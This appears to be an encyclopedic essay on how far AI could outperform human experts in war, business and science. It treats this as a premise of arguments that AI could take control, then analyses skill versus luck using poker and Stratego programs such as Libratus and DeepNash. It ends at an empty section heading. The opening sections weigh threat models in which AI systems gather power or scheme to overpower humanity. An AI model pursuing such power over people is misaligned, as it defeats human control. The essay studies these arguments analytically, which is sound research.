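# How Much Room Is There Above Human Experts in War, Politics, Business and Science?

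## What headroom is and why the argument for AI catastrophe needs it

Headroom is the gap between the best possible performance at a task and the best that human experts achieve. It matters in debates about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the future away from people. Those who fear that outcome usually reason that a mind much smarter than ours would beat us at the things that decide who holds power, such as war, trade, invention and persuasion. Some safety researchers doubt this step. Greater intelligence helps only where it is possible to do better than skilled people already do, and at some tasks the best human experts may be close to the limit. Nobody has measured how much room is left in war, business or science, so people on both sides argue from games, theory and the record of human experts.

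### The step that needs a wide margin

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the standard argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI before criticising it. In her outline, if people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, those systems will probably pursue goals. The goals will probably be so far from ours that the result would be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The systems would also be able to take control, so the future would very likely go badly.

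Headroom matters to the claim that AI systems could take control. Grace describes a fast and a slow way this could happen. AI systems might become extremely good at designing technology and at strategic scheming, perhaps after a cycle in which AI improves AI, and rapidly destroy humanity. Or they might gradually gather power and resources, which they could get more easily than people because they would be far more intelligent.

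The slow way requires AI to be much more capable than the best humans. An AI that negotiated, invested and planned only slightly better than they do, and that started with no money, legal rights or allies, would have no obvious way to overtake people who have all three. Grace devotes a separate part of her critique to evidence that intelligence often fails to outweigh such advantages. One version of the quick way requires a smaller margin. Grace allows that minds only slightly more capable than ours may be able to find highly destructive ideas, in which case a small lead in one field, such as weapons technology, could be enough.

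The argument strictly requires a decisive edge, meaning an advantage large enough to settle a contest despite luck and the other side's resources. A small lead over the experts is sometimes enough, but some contests require a huge one. No system's lead can exceed the distance from the experts to the task's ceiling, which is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. "The experts" are the best individual humans with their usual tools, unless a writer chooses another baseline.

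### Winning more often and gaining more

People who ask how much room there is above human experts may be asking whether an AI could win more often or whether there is more value to be won, and these two questions have different answers.

Suppose two shops compete for the same 100 customers and advertise equally well, so each gets 50. One shop starts using an AI that writes much better advertisements, and its share rises to 80. The total number of customers hasn't changed, and once the other shop buys the same AI, each goes back to 50 and both are paying for the AI. The contest for customers is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Grace says that in such games AI systems can probably do much better than humans in the sense of beating them, but cannot get more out of the situation than humans ever did. Whether that counts as much headroom or little, she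 says, depends on what one is asking.

The question about winning matters more for the catastrophe argument, because an AI could take control from people without the total amount of control growing. (Grace also doubts that control is zero-sum, as the argument seems to assume, and finds the concept hard to pin down.) Zero-sum contests are reassuring only when all sides get the improvement at about the same time, as with the two shops. If only one side has the better system, the other side can still lose, even though the contest creates no new value.

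The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so nobody will make one that is twice as valuable to the person eating. But a manufacturer whose fork is 1% better than every rival's, at the same price, might still take most of the market.

### Tic-tac-toe and the Elo scale

Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of a game with a ceiling on skill. The board has nine squares, so two players can fill it in at most 362,880 orders (9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1), and many games end sooner. A careful player never loses. Even an AI with unlimited computing power, if it keeps to the rules, can do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old, because the child already plays as well as possible.

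For games with more room, players need a way to measure the gap, and chess players use the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If d is the first player's rating minus the second player's, the first player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, a 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, and an 800-point lead gives about 99%. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 points. By the formula, the best player would then lose about one point in 100,000 games, so humans already differ by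 decisive margins at chess.

The Elo scale measures only differences between players, and no rating on it marks perfect play. An expected score also doesn't show how many games were won and how many were drawn. A player could score 91% over a hundred games with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. A ceiling on skill shows up in the draws. Suppose a tic-tac-toe expert makes one mistake in a hundred games against a perfect opponent who punishes every mistake. The perfect player wins one game and draws 99, scoring 50.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. If the expert makes a mistake once in ten games, the lead is about 35 points. Because the perfect player can't improve, the lead can grow further only if the expert plays worse.

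### Where Grace expects little room, and where she expects much

Grace treats headroom as varying from task to task. She lists tic-tac-toe, reliably solving a Rubik's cube, and extracting the energy from fuel as tasks where we know what the best performance looks like and people can get close to it.

Forks belong to a different group, in which people already enjoy most of the possible value. Grace notes that a machine might add improvements to the fork more than twice as fast as human designers do, and the forks would still not be twice as good. This kind of limit comes from how much anyone can want from a fork and has little to do with how clever the designer is.

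The last reason a task may lack headroom is that better performance soon becomes intractable. For some classes of problem, computer scientists know limits on how well any method can do across the whole class. Prediction is also limited in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones, and Grace supposes that AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than humans can. Tic-tac-toe lacks headroom because it is so simple, but weather forecasting may lack it because the atmosphere is so complicated, so a hard task does not necessarily have much headroom.

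She then names four kinds of task in which she finds a lot of room likely. One is competitive tasks, where, as with the two shops, being a little better keeps helping while the opponent keeps taking back what you won. Another is work that is twice as good when done twice as fast, provided that thinking time limits the speed. A third is tasks where some argument suggests that the best possible performance is radically better than anything seen so far. Her example is chess, where it might be possible to work out theoretically how high a rating perfect play would have, though she did not know the answer.

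Her last kind is tasks for which people use very inefficient methods. She suggests that before calculators existed, one could perhaps have predicted that they would beat us at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and holding digits does not look inherently hard. She suspects that much expert thinking is similarly improvised. For example, she says that when she thinks about macroeconomics, she seems to be using her intuitions about water.

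Grace also describes a world where headroom is small. Advertisements become much better, but resistance to them soon does too. Brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers, and verdicts come out as before. Plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before the world's uncertainty makes them fail. Science has a short golden age, after which it moves extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them.

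Her own estimate of the headroom in the domains that matter is "a lot, but it isn't obvious". The list can't be used to measure it, partly because the important domains have features from both sides of the list. War is competitive and rewards fast thinking, which suggests a lot of headroom, but it is also full of events that nobody can foresee, which suggests little. Companies compete too, but their products may already deliver most of what buyers want from them. Estimating the headroom in war or business therefore requires finding out which of these features matter most there.

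### An upper limit can still be far away

An upper limit on intelligence does not by itself show how far below it people are. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of artificial intelligence, works through this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and a colleague had turned this definition into a score between 0 and 1, which is an agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent he calls AIXI has the highest possible score. Intelligence in this sense has an upper limit, which at face value would rule out an intelligence explosion.

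Hutter then compares two small worlds. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, a learner can find optimal strategies by playing against itself, and after that more speed cannot improve its play. A world of chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no feasible computer can carry out that search. Players can therefore keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it. The real world resembles chess in this respect, since no computer can run AIXI either.

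How much headroom remains also depends on how performance is measured. If perfect chess scores 1 and a program improves from 0.98 to 0.99, it gains 0.01. Hutter points out that one could just as well measure the program by 1/(1 − score), which rises from 50 to 100 and approaches infinity as the program nears perfection. He finds the ordinary scale more plausible, but raises the possibility that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage over another agent could be decisive for survival or power, as split seconds are in sport (an analogy he calls weak). Headroom that is small on one scale could therefore still allow a decisive advantage. Elo ratings avoid some of this problem because they are based on the results of contests.

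Hutter considers the possibility that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He doubts it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop near us. He presents this as an extrapolation. His scale also averages performance over all sorts of environments, so people could be far below the top of it and still be close to the best possible performance in some particular contest that matters for power.

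A ceiling also applies only to a task with fixed boundaries. Grace limits her tic-tac-toe example to "playing within the rules". In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to shape the classical argument, distinguishes logical chess, where the rules of the game are the only laws of physics, from real-world chess, where a player can bribe the opponent, drug them or rearrange the board while they look away. The ceiling on logical chess therefore does not apply to real-world chess.

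The companion entry *Rich domain* generalises the distinction. A domain is rich for us if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies by searching, and if our knowledge of its mechanics does not let us easily show that a goal is unachievable. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go. War and business count as rich because they have no set of rules that is physically impossible to break.

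That weakens the comparison between tic-tac-toe and real conflict, but it does not show that real conflict has much headroom. People cannot prove where the ceiling is in a rich domain. Such a domain could have a vast number of untried strategies, hardly any of which beat what good generals or managers already do.

### Whether chess is a misleading model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting machines to surpass the best humans everywhere by as much as they have at chess. They think humans lose at chess mainly because they are slower, and that speed seldom matters elsewhere because most tasks don't require rapid sequential calculation or fast reactions. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast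 part and people keep control of the whole.

They therefore predict that AI will far outperform humans in relatively few real cognitive tasks. In many others, they expect a high irreducible error (the error that remains however good the predictor is) and expect that humans are already close to that limit. Their two examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interest. They concede that the predictions are hard to make precise, since trained people have minor weaknesses such as limited patience.

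Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have the help of AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. Grace similarly writes that an AI artist would be much faster than a human of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI art tools. This baseline also closes the gap at chess, since a grandmaster with a chess program can play whatever the program recommends, although neither the ceiling of chess nor the grandmaster's own skill has changed. The comparison measures whether people keep access to the strongest tools and can rely on them, not how much headroom there is above the best individual experts.

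The importance of speed depends on whether extra thinking improves the decision. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while the world around it does not. The agent has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, up to some limit that scarce information may impose. A planner who does a month of staff work in an afternoon may benefit without needing fast reflexes. So the claim that speed rarely matters is strongest where experts already have time to think a problem through and lack only facts, and much weaker where they face a deadline and have more information than they can digest. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so their essay gives little direct support to a claim about war.

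The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members accept that some error is irreducible, but see no reason to put the limit at the human level. They argue that there is no single human level, since the most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools and methods then improve the best further. They write that taking the current champion as the limit would be like seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. They add that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on our ancestors to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest.

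The village argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the best humans are at the ceiling, but it doesn't estimate how much room is above them. It also fails for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where the best player in a village draws with the best in the world. For each task, we can look up whether larger populations keep producing better performers. Where the very best experts reliably beat the merely excellent ones, at least the excellent ones have not reached the limit.

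### How much of the world needs headroom

In October 2022, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. Grace asks about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to keep building more capable systems, and they first change the question to whether some later system will be able to overpower humanity.

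They discuss headroom only briefly. They find it very clear that some economically valuable tasks have a lot of it, which gives companies a reason to build very powerful systems. They find it equally clear that there is a lot of headroom at "taking over the world", by which they mean that AI will be better at taking over than people are at defending. They add that the argument for catastrophe does not require most tasks to have much headroom, so they are not persuaded by examples of tasks without it.

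The logical point is correct, because having no room to improve forks or tic-tac-toe play doesn't make anyone safer if one route to control remains open. But the claim about taking over the world is the conclusion in dispute, and Jenner and Treutlein do not argue for it. They only guess that most of their readers will agree.

Their discussion of competition also bears on Grace's zero-sum contests. Suppose one party uses AI to place its election advertisements. The other party now has the harder task of beating an opponent with a powerful AI, so it has a reason to want a stronger system. Neither party gains anything lasting, but each round pushes developers to build more capable AI. A contest with nothing more to gain can therefore lead to systems that are dangerous in other areas.

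Their point that one open route is enough holds in full if a single contest could settle who has control, for example through a weapon nobody can defend against. But a plan that requires winning several contests, such as raising money, gaining human allies and then defeating an army, needs a sufficient edge in each, so a low ceiling in any one could stop it.

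## How luck dilutes skill and how repetition restores it

How large an edge a side needs depends on how much luck the contest involves and how often the two sides meet. A good poker player can easily finish an evening behind a worse one, but after 100,000 hands she is almost certainly ahead.

### The chance of being ahead after many rounds

Suppose the better player gains d per round on average. Single rounds scatter around that average with standard deviation s, which measures the typical size of luck in one round. After n rounds the average lead is n × d. Luck grows too, but more slowly, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If the rounds are independent, its typical size after n rounds is s√n. The ratio of lead to luck is therefore d√n/s, and when n is large

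chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(d√n/s)

Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, is the chance that a quantity following a bell curve is less than x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. Because the edge is multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, a player with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to reach the same chance.

In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals who specialise in that game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. They put the probability of such a result by luck alone at 0.0002, which means the program's lead was about 3.5 times the typical effect of luck over the whole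 match. If s is the typical effect of luck on a single hand, then 0.147 × √120,000 / s ≈ 3.5. This makes s about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times the program's average gain per hand.

| Hands played | Average lead (big blinds) | Typical luck (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 140 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 443 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,470 | 1,400 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 14,700 | 4,427 | above 99.9% |

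A poker program beat the best specialists by a margin that Brown and Sandholm call "massive and unambiguous." But after 1,000 hands, it would have been behind more than a third of the time.

The organisers also tried to reduce the effect of luck. According to Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, they paired the professionals so that one member of each pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other. If the program had strong cards against one professional, his partner had the same cards against the program, so much of the luck of the deal cancelled in the total. The professionals also agreed to play more hands than in a 2015 match, which an earlier Carnegie Mellon program had lost. The 0.0002 figure treats all hands as independent, so it seems to leave out this cancelling, and the table describes ordinary poker better than the match. Both sides also adapted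 as they played, and Brown and Sandholm offer the figure only to give an idea of the variance.

Human players follow the same curve. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used 456 million records from online poker, each showing one player's result in one hand. They identified the best and worst 1% of players over six months, then compared random samples of the hands those players played in the next six months. The best players were behind the worst in 47% of comparisons after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. The average gap was 0.212 big blinds a hand. With that gap and an s of about 12 for the difference between the two players, the formula reproduces all four figures to within a percentage point. This agreement supports the bell curve but doesn't test the assumption that hands are independent, because sampling them at random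 made them so. Potter van Loon and colleagues concede that real hands may depend on one another, in which case skill would take longer to show.

### What twice the skill buys

Many contests have only a winner and a loser, with no running total. For these, economists often use a contest success function, which Gordon Tullock made popular in work on lobbying:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, x and y measure what the two sides bring to the contest, and r sets how strongly a difference between them affects the outcome. At r = 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever it brings. If the first side brings twice as much as the second, its chance is 2^r/(2^r + 1), which is 67% at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 97% at r = 5.

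The value of r depends partly on the length of the contest. A side with a 67% chance of winning each round has a 79% chance of winning a best-of-five series, about the same as its chance in a single round at r = 2. Adding rounds therefore raises r without changing the game.

The formula is equivalent to the Elo curve, with twice the skill worth about 120 × r rating points. It has a weakness that matters for any claim about AI, which is that skill, unlike money or soldiers, has no unit in which one general can have twice as much as another. We can therefore infer only the combined effect of r and the skill ratio from results. If the best players in a game rarely beat the others, the game may be mostly luck, or the players may be about equally good.

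### Measuring skill against chance in real games

Courts in many countries treat games of chance differently from games of skill, so economists have tried to tell them apart. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, gave every player in several large databases an Elo rating, calibrated for each game to predict results as well as possible. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so all ratings end up nearly the same. The wider the spread of ratings, the more skill matters.

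As a benchmark, they replaced a random half of more than four million chess results with coin flips, keeping the usual share of draws, and rated the players again. The table gives the standard deviation of regular players' ratings, the chance that a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins a match, and the number of matches that player needs for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

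| Game | Spread of ratings | Chance of winning one match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess, half coin flips | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 105 |

The repetition formula gives almost the same counts. A poker player who wins 53.3% of matches has an average net gain of 0.066 wins per match, with a standard deviation close to 1, and needs about 104 matches for a 75% chance of leading. Potter van Loon and colleagues explain what the 75% threshold means. If skill decided half of all contests and a coin flip the other half, the better player would win all of the first half and half of the second, or 75% overall.

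By this measure, two-player poker involves about as much skill as chess with three in four results replaced by coin flips. Duersch and colleagues, one of whom paid for his studies by playing poker, explain that professionals turn a small edge into a living by playing a great many matches, often several at once, and by looking for weak opponents. The average rating gap between two poker players who meet is 1.32 standard deviations, against 0.66 in chess.

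The rankings do not measure how much room there is above the best players. The poker players had paid $3.50 to enter, the tennis players were professionals, and the Go players were users of one website. In any game, a group of mixed ability produces a wider spread of ratings than a group of similar ability. A narrow spread also doesn't show that the best players are close to perfect, because no Elo rating corresponds to perfect play.

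Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas. Before looking at the results, they used published rankings and earlier winnings to class 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled. Those 720 earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Much of the gap came from the largest tournament. Without it, the highly skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

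The skilled players' advantage was much smaller in individual comparisons. When Levitt and Miles matched a skilled player with another entrant in the same tournament, the skilled one finished higher 54.9% of the time. They could compare only pairs in which at least one player had won prize money. Similarly, baseball teams that had reached the previous season's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. A player who does only slightly better than others in each pairing can still make a good profit, because prizes rise steeply for the last few players left and the skilled players entered about 12 tournaments each, compared with 2 for the rest.

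One of the six signs of skill that Levitt and Miles used, having won a World Series tournament in an earlier year, was a poor predictor of returns. The 311 entrants who had done so lost 14.3% of their fees, hardly better than the unskilled group. Some may have been past their best, but a single victory over a large field is also weak evidence of skill, because someone would win even if all the entrants were equally skilled.

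### Why luck counts for more among good players

Luck tends to matter more as competitors improve, which Michael Mauboussin calls the "paradox of skill." In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credits the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no major-league baseball player had batted above .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. Williams was four standard deviations above the average player of his day. A player with the same lead in 2011 would have hit .380, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck Versus Skill in Investing* (2012), because the average players had drawn closer to the best.

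An explanation in Hedge Fund Alpha uses two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. A competitor's result is the sum of one card from each. If both jars have a standard deviation of 3, each accounts for half the variance in results (9 out of 18). If training makes the average competitor much better but reduces the standard deviation of skill to 1, luck accounts for nine-tenths of the variance (9 out of 10).

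The paradox is about differences among rivals, so by itself it does not limit how well an outsider could do. In the second version of the jars, a competitor whose skill is one point above a rival's wins 59% of the time, while one whose skill is ten points higher wins 99% of the time, even though luck varies just as much. Whether anyone could be ten points better depends on why the experts' skills converged. They may all be close to the highest skill possible, or they may have learned from the same teachers and have the same human limits. Luck's share of their results would be the same either way.

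If all sides used equally good AI systems, their skill would vary little and luck would again decide most of the results.

### When repetition fails

The formula assumes many independent rounds, a player who can stay in the game, and a fixed amount of luck in each round. But a coup or a surprise attack may happen only once, and a player with Libratus's edge has barely better than even odds in one hand of poker. One round is enough for the better player to win reliably if the difference in skill is large compared with the luck in that round. In the chess data of Duersch and colleagues, a player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st percentile in 99.3% of single games.

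The same luck can also affect many rounds. A commander who relies on a wrong map will make many mistakes because of it, and an investor's hundred purchases may all depend on one forecast. If the luck in any two rounds has correlation ρ, the chance of being ahead never rises above Φ(d/(s√ρ)), however many rounds are played. When the edge per round is small, even a very small correlation matters. With Libratus's figures, a correlation of 1 in 10,000 would limit the chance to about 85%, the same as after 10,000 independent hands.

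A player who runs out of money has to stop, and her average gain no longer helps. If she has a reserve of B and keeps playing against much richer opponents, her chance of eventually going broke is about e^(−2dB/s²). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or $14.72 a hand. Both players began every hand with $20,000, or 200 big blinds, so no run of losses could end the match. With only one such stack, never refilled, Libratus would eventually have gone broke roughly 74% of the time against much richer opponents. With ten stacks the risk would have been 5%. If both sides had put up one stack and played until one of them had everything, Libratus would have won only about 57% of the time. These figures are rough, since one hand can cost a whole stack and sensible players change their style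 as money runs low, but they show why a skilled newcomer with few resources is in a weaker position than its average gain suggests.

A weaker side can deliberately increase the role of luck. If it doubles the spread of results in each round without losing more on average, the stronger side needs four times as many rounds to have the same chance of finishing ahead. Against Libratus, that would have cut the program's chance of leading after 10,000 hands from 85% to 70%. Raising the stakes usually increases the weaker side's average loss, so it helps only if the spread grows faster than that loss. Levitt and Miles describe tournament players who accept being knocked out earlier most of the time in return for a large pile of chips when they survive. A side that expects to lose a long contest has a similar reason to stake everything on one battle, and a stronger side has reason to refuse it.

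### Many small decisions inside one large contest

A war happens once but contains thousands of smaller decisions about supplies, targets and timing. A small edge in skill on each decision could accumulate, as Libratus's did over 120,000 hands of poker, if their results are additive and no single decision dominates the rest.

Suppose a planner's edge and the effect of luck both grow in proportion to what is at stake in each decision. The effective number of rounds is then the square of the summed stakes divided by the sum of the squared stakes. A campaign of 1,000 equal decisions counts as 1,000 rounds, but adding one decision that matters as much as all the others together cuts the count to about 4. A small edge in logistics would help a planner a great deal in the first campaign and little in the second.

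In the two-player poker matches studied by Duersch and colleagues, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent won only 53% of the time, even though each match was a series of hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues point out that the compulsory bets grow relative to the players' chips as a tournament goes on, so chance matters more in the later hands. Early luck also carries forward, since players with many chips can put pressure on those with few. A chess game is also a series of decisions, but chance doesn't change the position between moves, and an early advantage lasts until somebody makes a mistake.

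In other plans every step has to succeed, so a small improvement per step can be worth more than the formula implies. A plan with ten independent steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Decisions that experts already make about as well as possible add no edge, however many a campaign contains. The reply therefore depends on how many of the thousands of decisions leave room for improvement, and on whether the same few unknown facts determine their outcomes.

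## Poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess

In poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess, players make long series of decisions without knowing all the facts. Programs have beaten some of the best human specialists in all three games, and the margins of victory roughly measure how much better the specialists could have played.

### Why good players randomise

All three are games of imperfect information, in which players do not see everything that matters, such as the opponent's cards. In ordinary chess, the best move depends only on the position. When some facts are hidden, it also depends on what the player would have done in other situations. A poker player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting. If she bluffs with every weak hand, her opponent learns to match her bets. Brown and Sandholm point out that an action's value depends on how often a player takes it. She therefore has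 to bluff at random, at a frequency that keeps her opponent unsure.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a coin game to show how such frequencies arise. Call the players Ann and Bob. Each secretly chooses heads or tails. Ann wins 1 point from Bob if both choose heads, 2 points if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. If she always goes for the bigger prize, Bob always chooses heads and she wins nothing. Suppose she instead chooses heads two-thirds of the time, at random. Her average gain per round is then

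if Bob chooses heads: 2/3 × 1 = 2/3

if Bob chooses tails: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

Bob cannot hold Ann below two-thirds of a point, and if he also chooses heads two-thirds of the time, she cannot get more. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. The rules of this game favour Ann, but in a two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, or in which the players take turns in the better seat, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against anyone.

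Now suppose Ann tosses a fair coin. Bob's best reply is to choose heads every time, which leaves her with half a point per round, a sixth of a point less than she could have guaranteed. That sixth is the exploitability of her strategy, meaning how much more a perfectly adapted opponent could win against it than against equilibrium play.

Equilibrium play also has a drawback, which is that it can win less than a strategy that exploits an opponent's mistakes. If Bob carelessly chooses heads every time, Ann's equilibrium strategy still earns two-thirds of a point per round on average, no more than if he played well. She could earn a full point per round by always choosing heads too, but that would make her exploitable. If Bob noticed and switched to tails, she would earn nothing.

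A program that plays close to equilibrium can therefore win steadily only if its opponents make mistakes that hurt them even against a player who isn't looking for them. Once luck has evened out, its average gain is a lower bound on how far the opponents fall short of perfect play. This also holds for programs far from equilibrium, since a player perfectly adapted to the same opponents would win at least as much.

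### A form of poker with almost no room left

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet. The two-player version has about 10^13 decision points, few enough for a computer to work through all of them. Brown and Sandholm recount that an algorithm solved it almost exactly. Michael Bowling and three colleagues published that result in 2015. Even an opponent of unlimited intelligence would win almost nothing, on average, from a player who followed the solution.

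Limit hold'em thus has a known ceiling, as tic-tac-toe does, and a machine plays almost at that level. The ceiling applies only against a perfect opponent. A player who correctly guessed a beginner's habits could win more money from the beginner than the solution would.

### How Libratus worked

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit even once. Libratus, the program that beat four specialists in 2017, combined a rough plan for the whole game with detailed calculation for the part it had reached.

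Its designers first shrank the game. A bet of $101 hardly differs from one of $100, so the program considered only a selection of bet sizes. It also grouped similar hands, reducing 55 million possibilities on the third of the four betting rounds to 2.5 million groups. It then played the smaller game against itself. For each action at each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the mixture of actions it was using. It chose actions with higher regret more often in later hands. Over many hands, the average regret shrinks towards zero and the average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the smaller game. Brown and Sandholm call this average strategy the blueprint. It was detailed for the first two betting rounds and coarse for the last two.

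From the third round on, or sooner if little of the hand remained, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation. This is harder than in chess, because the right strategy depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how she has been playing. Earlier programs had assumed that the opponent followed the blueprint, so she could beat them by playing differently, just as Bob can beat Ann if she is sure that he will choose tails.

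To protect itself, Libratus looked for a new strategy that gave the opponent no more than the blueprint did, whatever her cards. Its calculation let her choose, for each hand she might hold, between playing on in the detailed game and collecting what that hand was worth under the blueprint. She would play on if the new strategy gave her more. If she made a bet that the blueprint didn't contain, such as $150, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included.

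In smaller versions of poker, the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Finer solving, assuming the opponent follows the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Finer solving with the imaginary choice | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

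The riskier method did best in one game but made the strategy almost ten times worse in another. Libratus still used it once in a hand, when it first reached the third round, because it needs less preparation. When opponents made bets outside the plan, rounding the bet to the nearest planned size gave an exploitability of 1,465, and solving again cut this to 119.

The last part of the system repaired the blueprint between sessions. Each night it picked three opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, then computed proper replies to them on a supercomputer. The professionals' search for weaknesses therefore guided the repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the professionals responded during the match by betting more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the late rounds, where the program was strongest.

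### What the professionals lost

The match lasted 20 days, and Libratus beat each of the four players individually. The players had good reason to try, because on top of a guaranteed $20,000 each, they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. They also studied the program together throughout the event.

These players, some of the best specialists in the world, lost an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, about a fifth of what they would have lost by folding every hand without looking. Always folding loses about 0.75 big blinds a hand, assuming the smaller compulsory bet is half the larger, as is usual. Because Libratus's play was largely not aimed at exploiting them, most of their loss came from their own mistakes. The gap to perfect play could be larger, because nobody has calculated how exploitable Libratus was in the full game.

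Much of the advantage came from the finer solving. The blueprint alone lost to the best earlier program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. The complete system beat that program by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

A rival program, DeepStack, appeared in the same year. It worked out its strategy during each hand and used a neural network to estimate the value of positions too far ahead to calculate. The professionals it beat were not specialists in the two-player game, and Brown and Sandholm note that it was never shown to beat the best earlier programs. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, extended superhuman play to six-player games, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player breaks even, so Pluribus's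 success is evidence about poker more than about equilibrium play in general.

### DeepNash and the Stratego experts

Stratego is a board wargame in which two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and try to capture the other's flag, which is one of those pieces. Each player sees where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A Texas hold'em player has to consider 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player faces more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and the computation that the poker methods need grows with that number.

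In 2022 DeepMind presented DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'* reported that it won 84% of its games against top human players. That was 42 wins in 50 games on the website Gravon, where DeepNash reached the top three but not first place.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to discount DeepNash's record on Gravon. Most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit in later games. Sokota and colleagues are not neutral, because they built a competing system, but DeepNash's demonstration games at the 2023 world championship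 support their view. It won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### How Ataraxos worked

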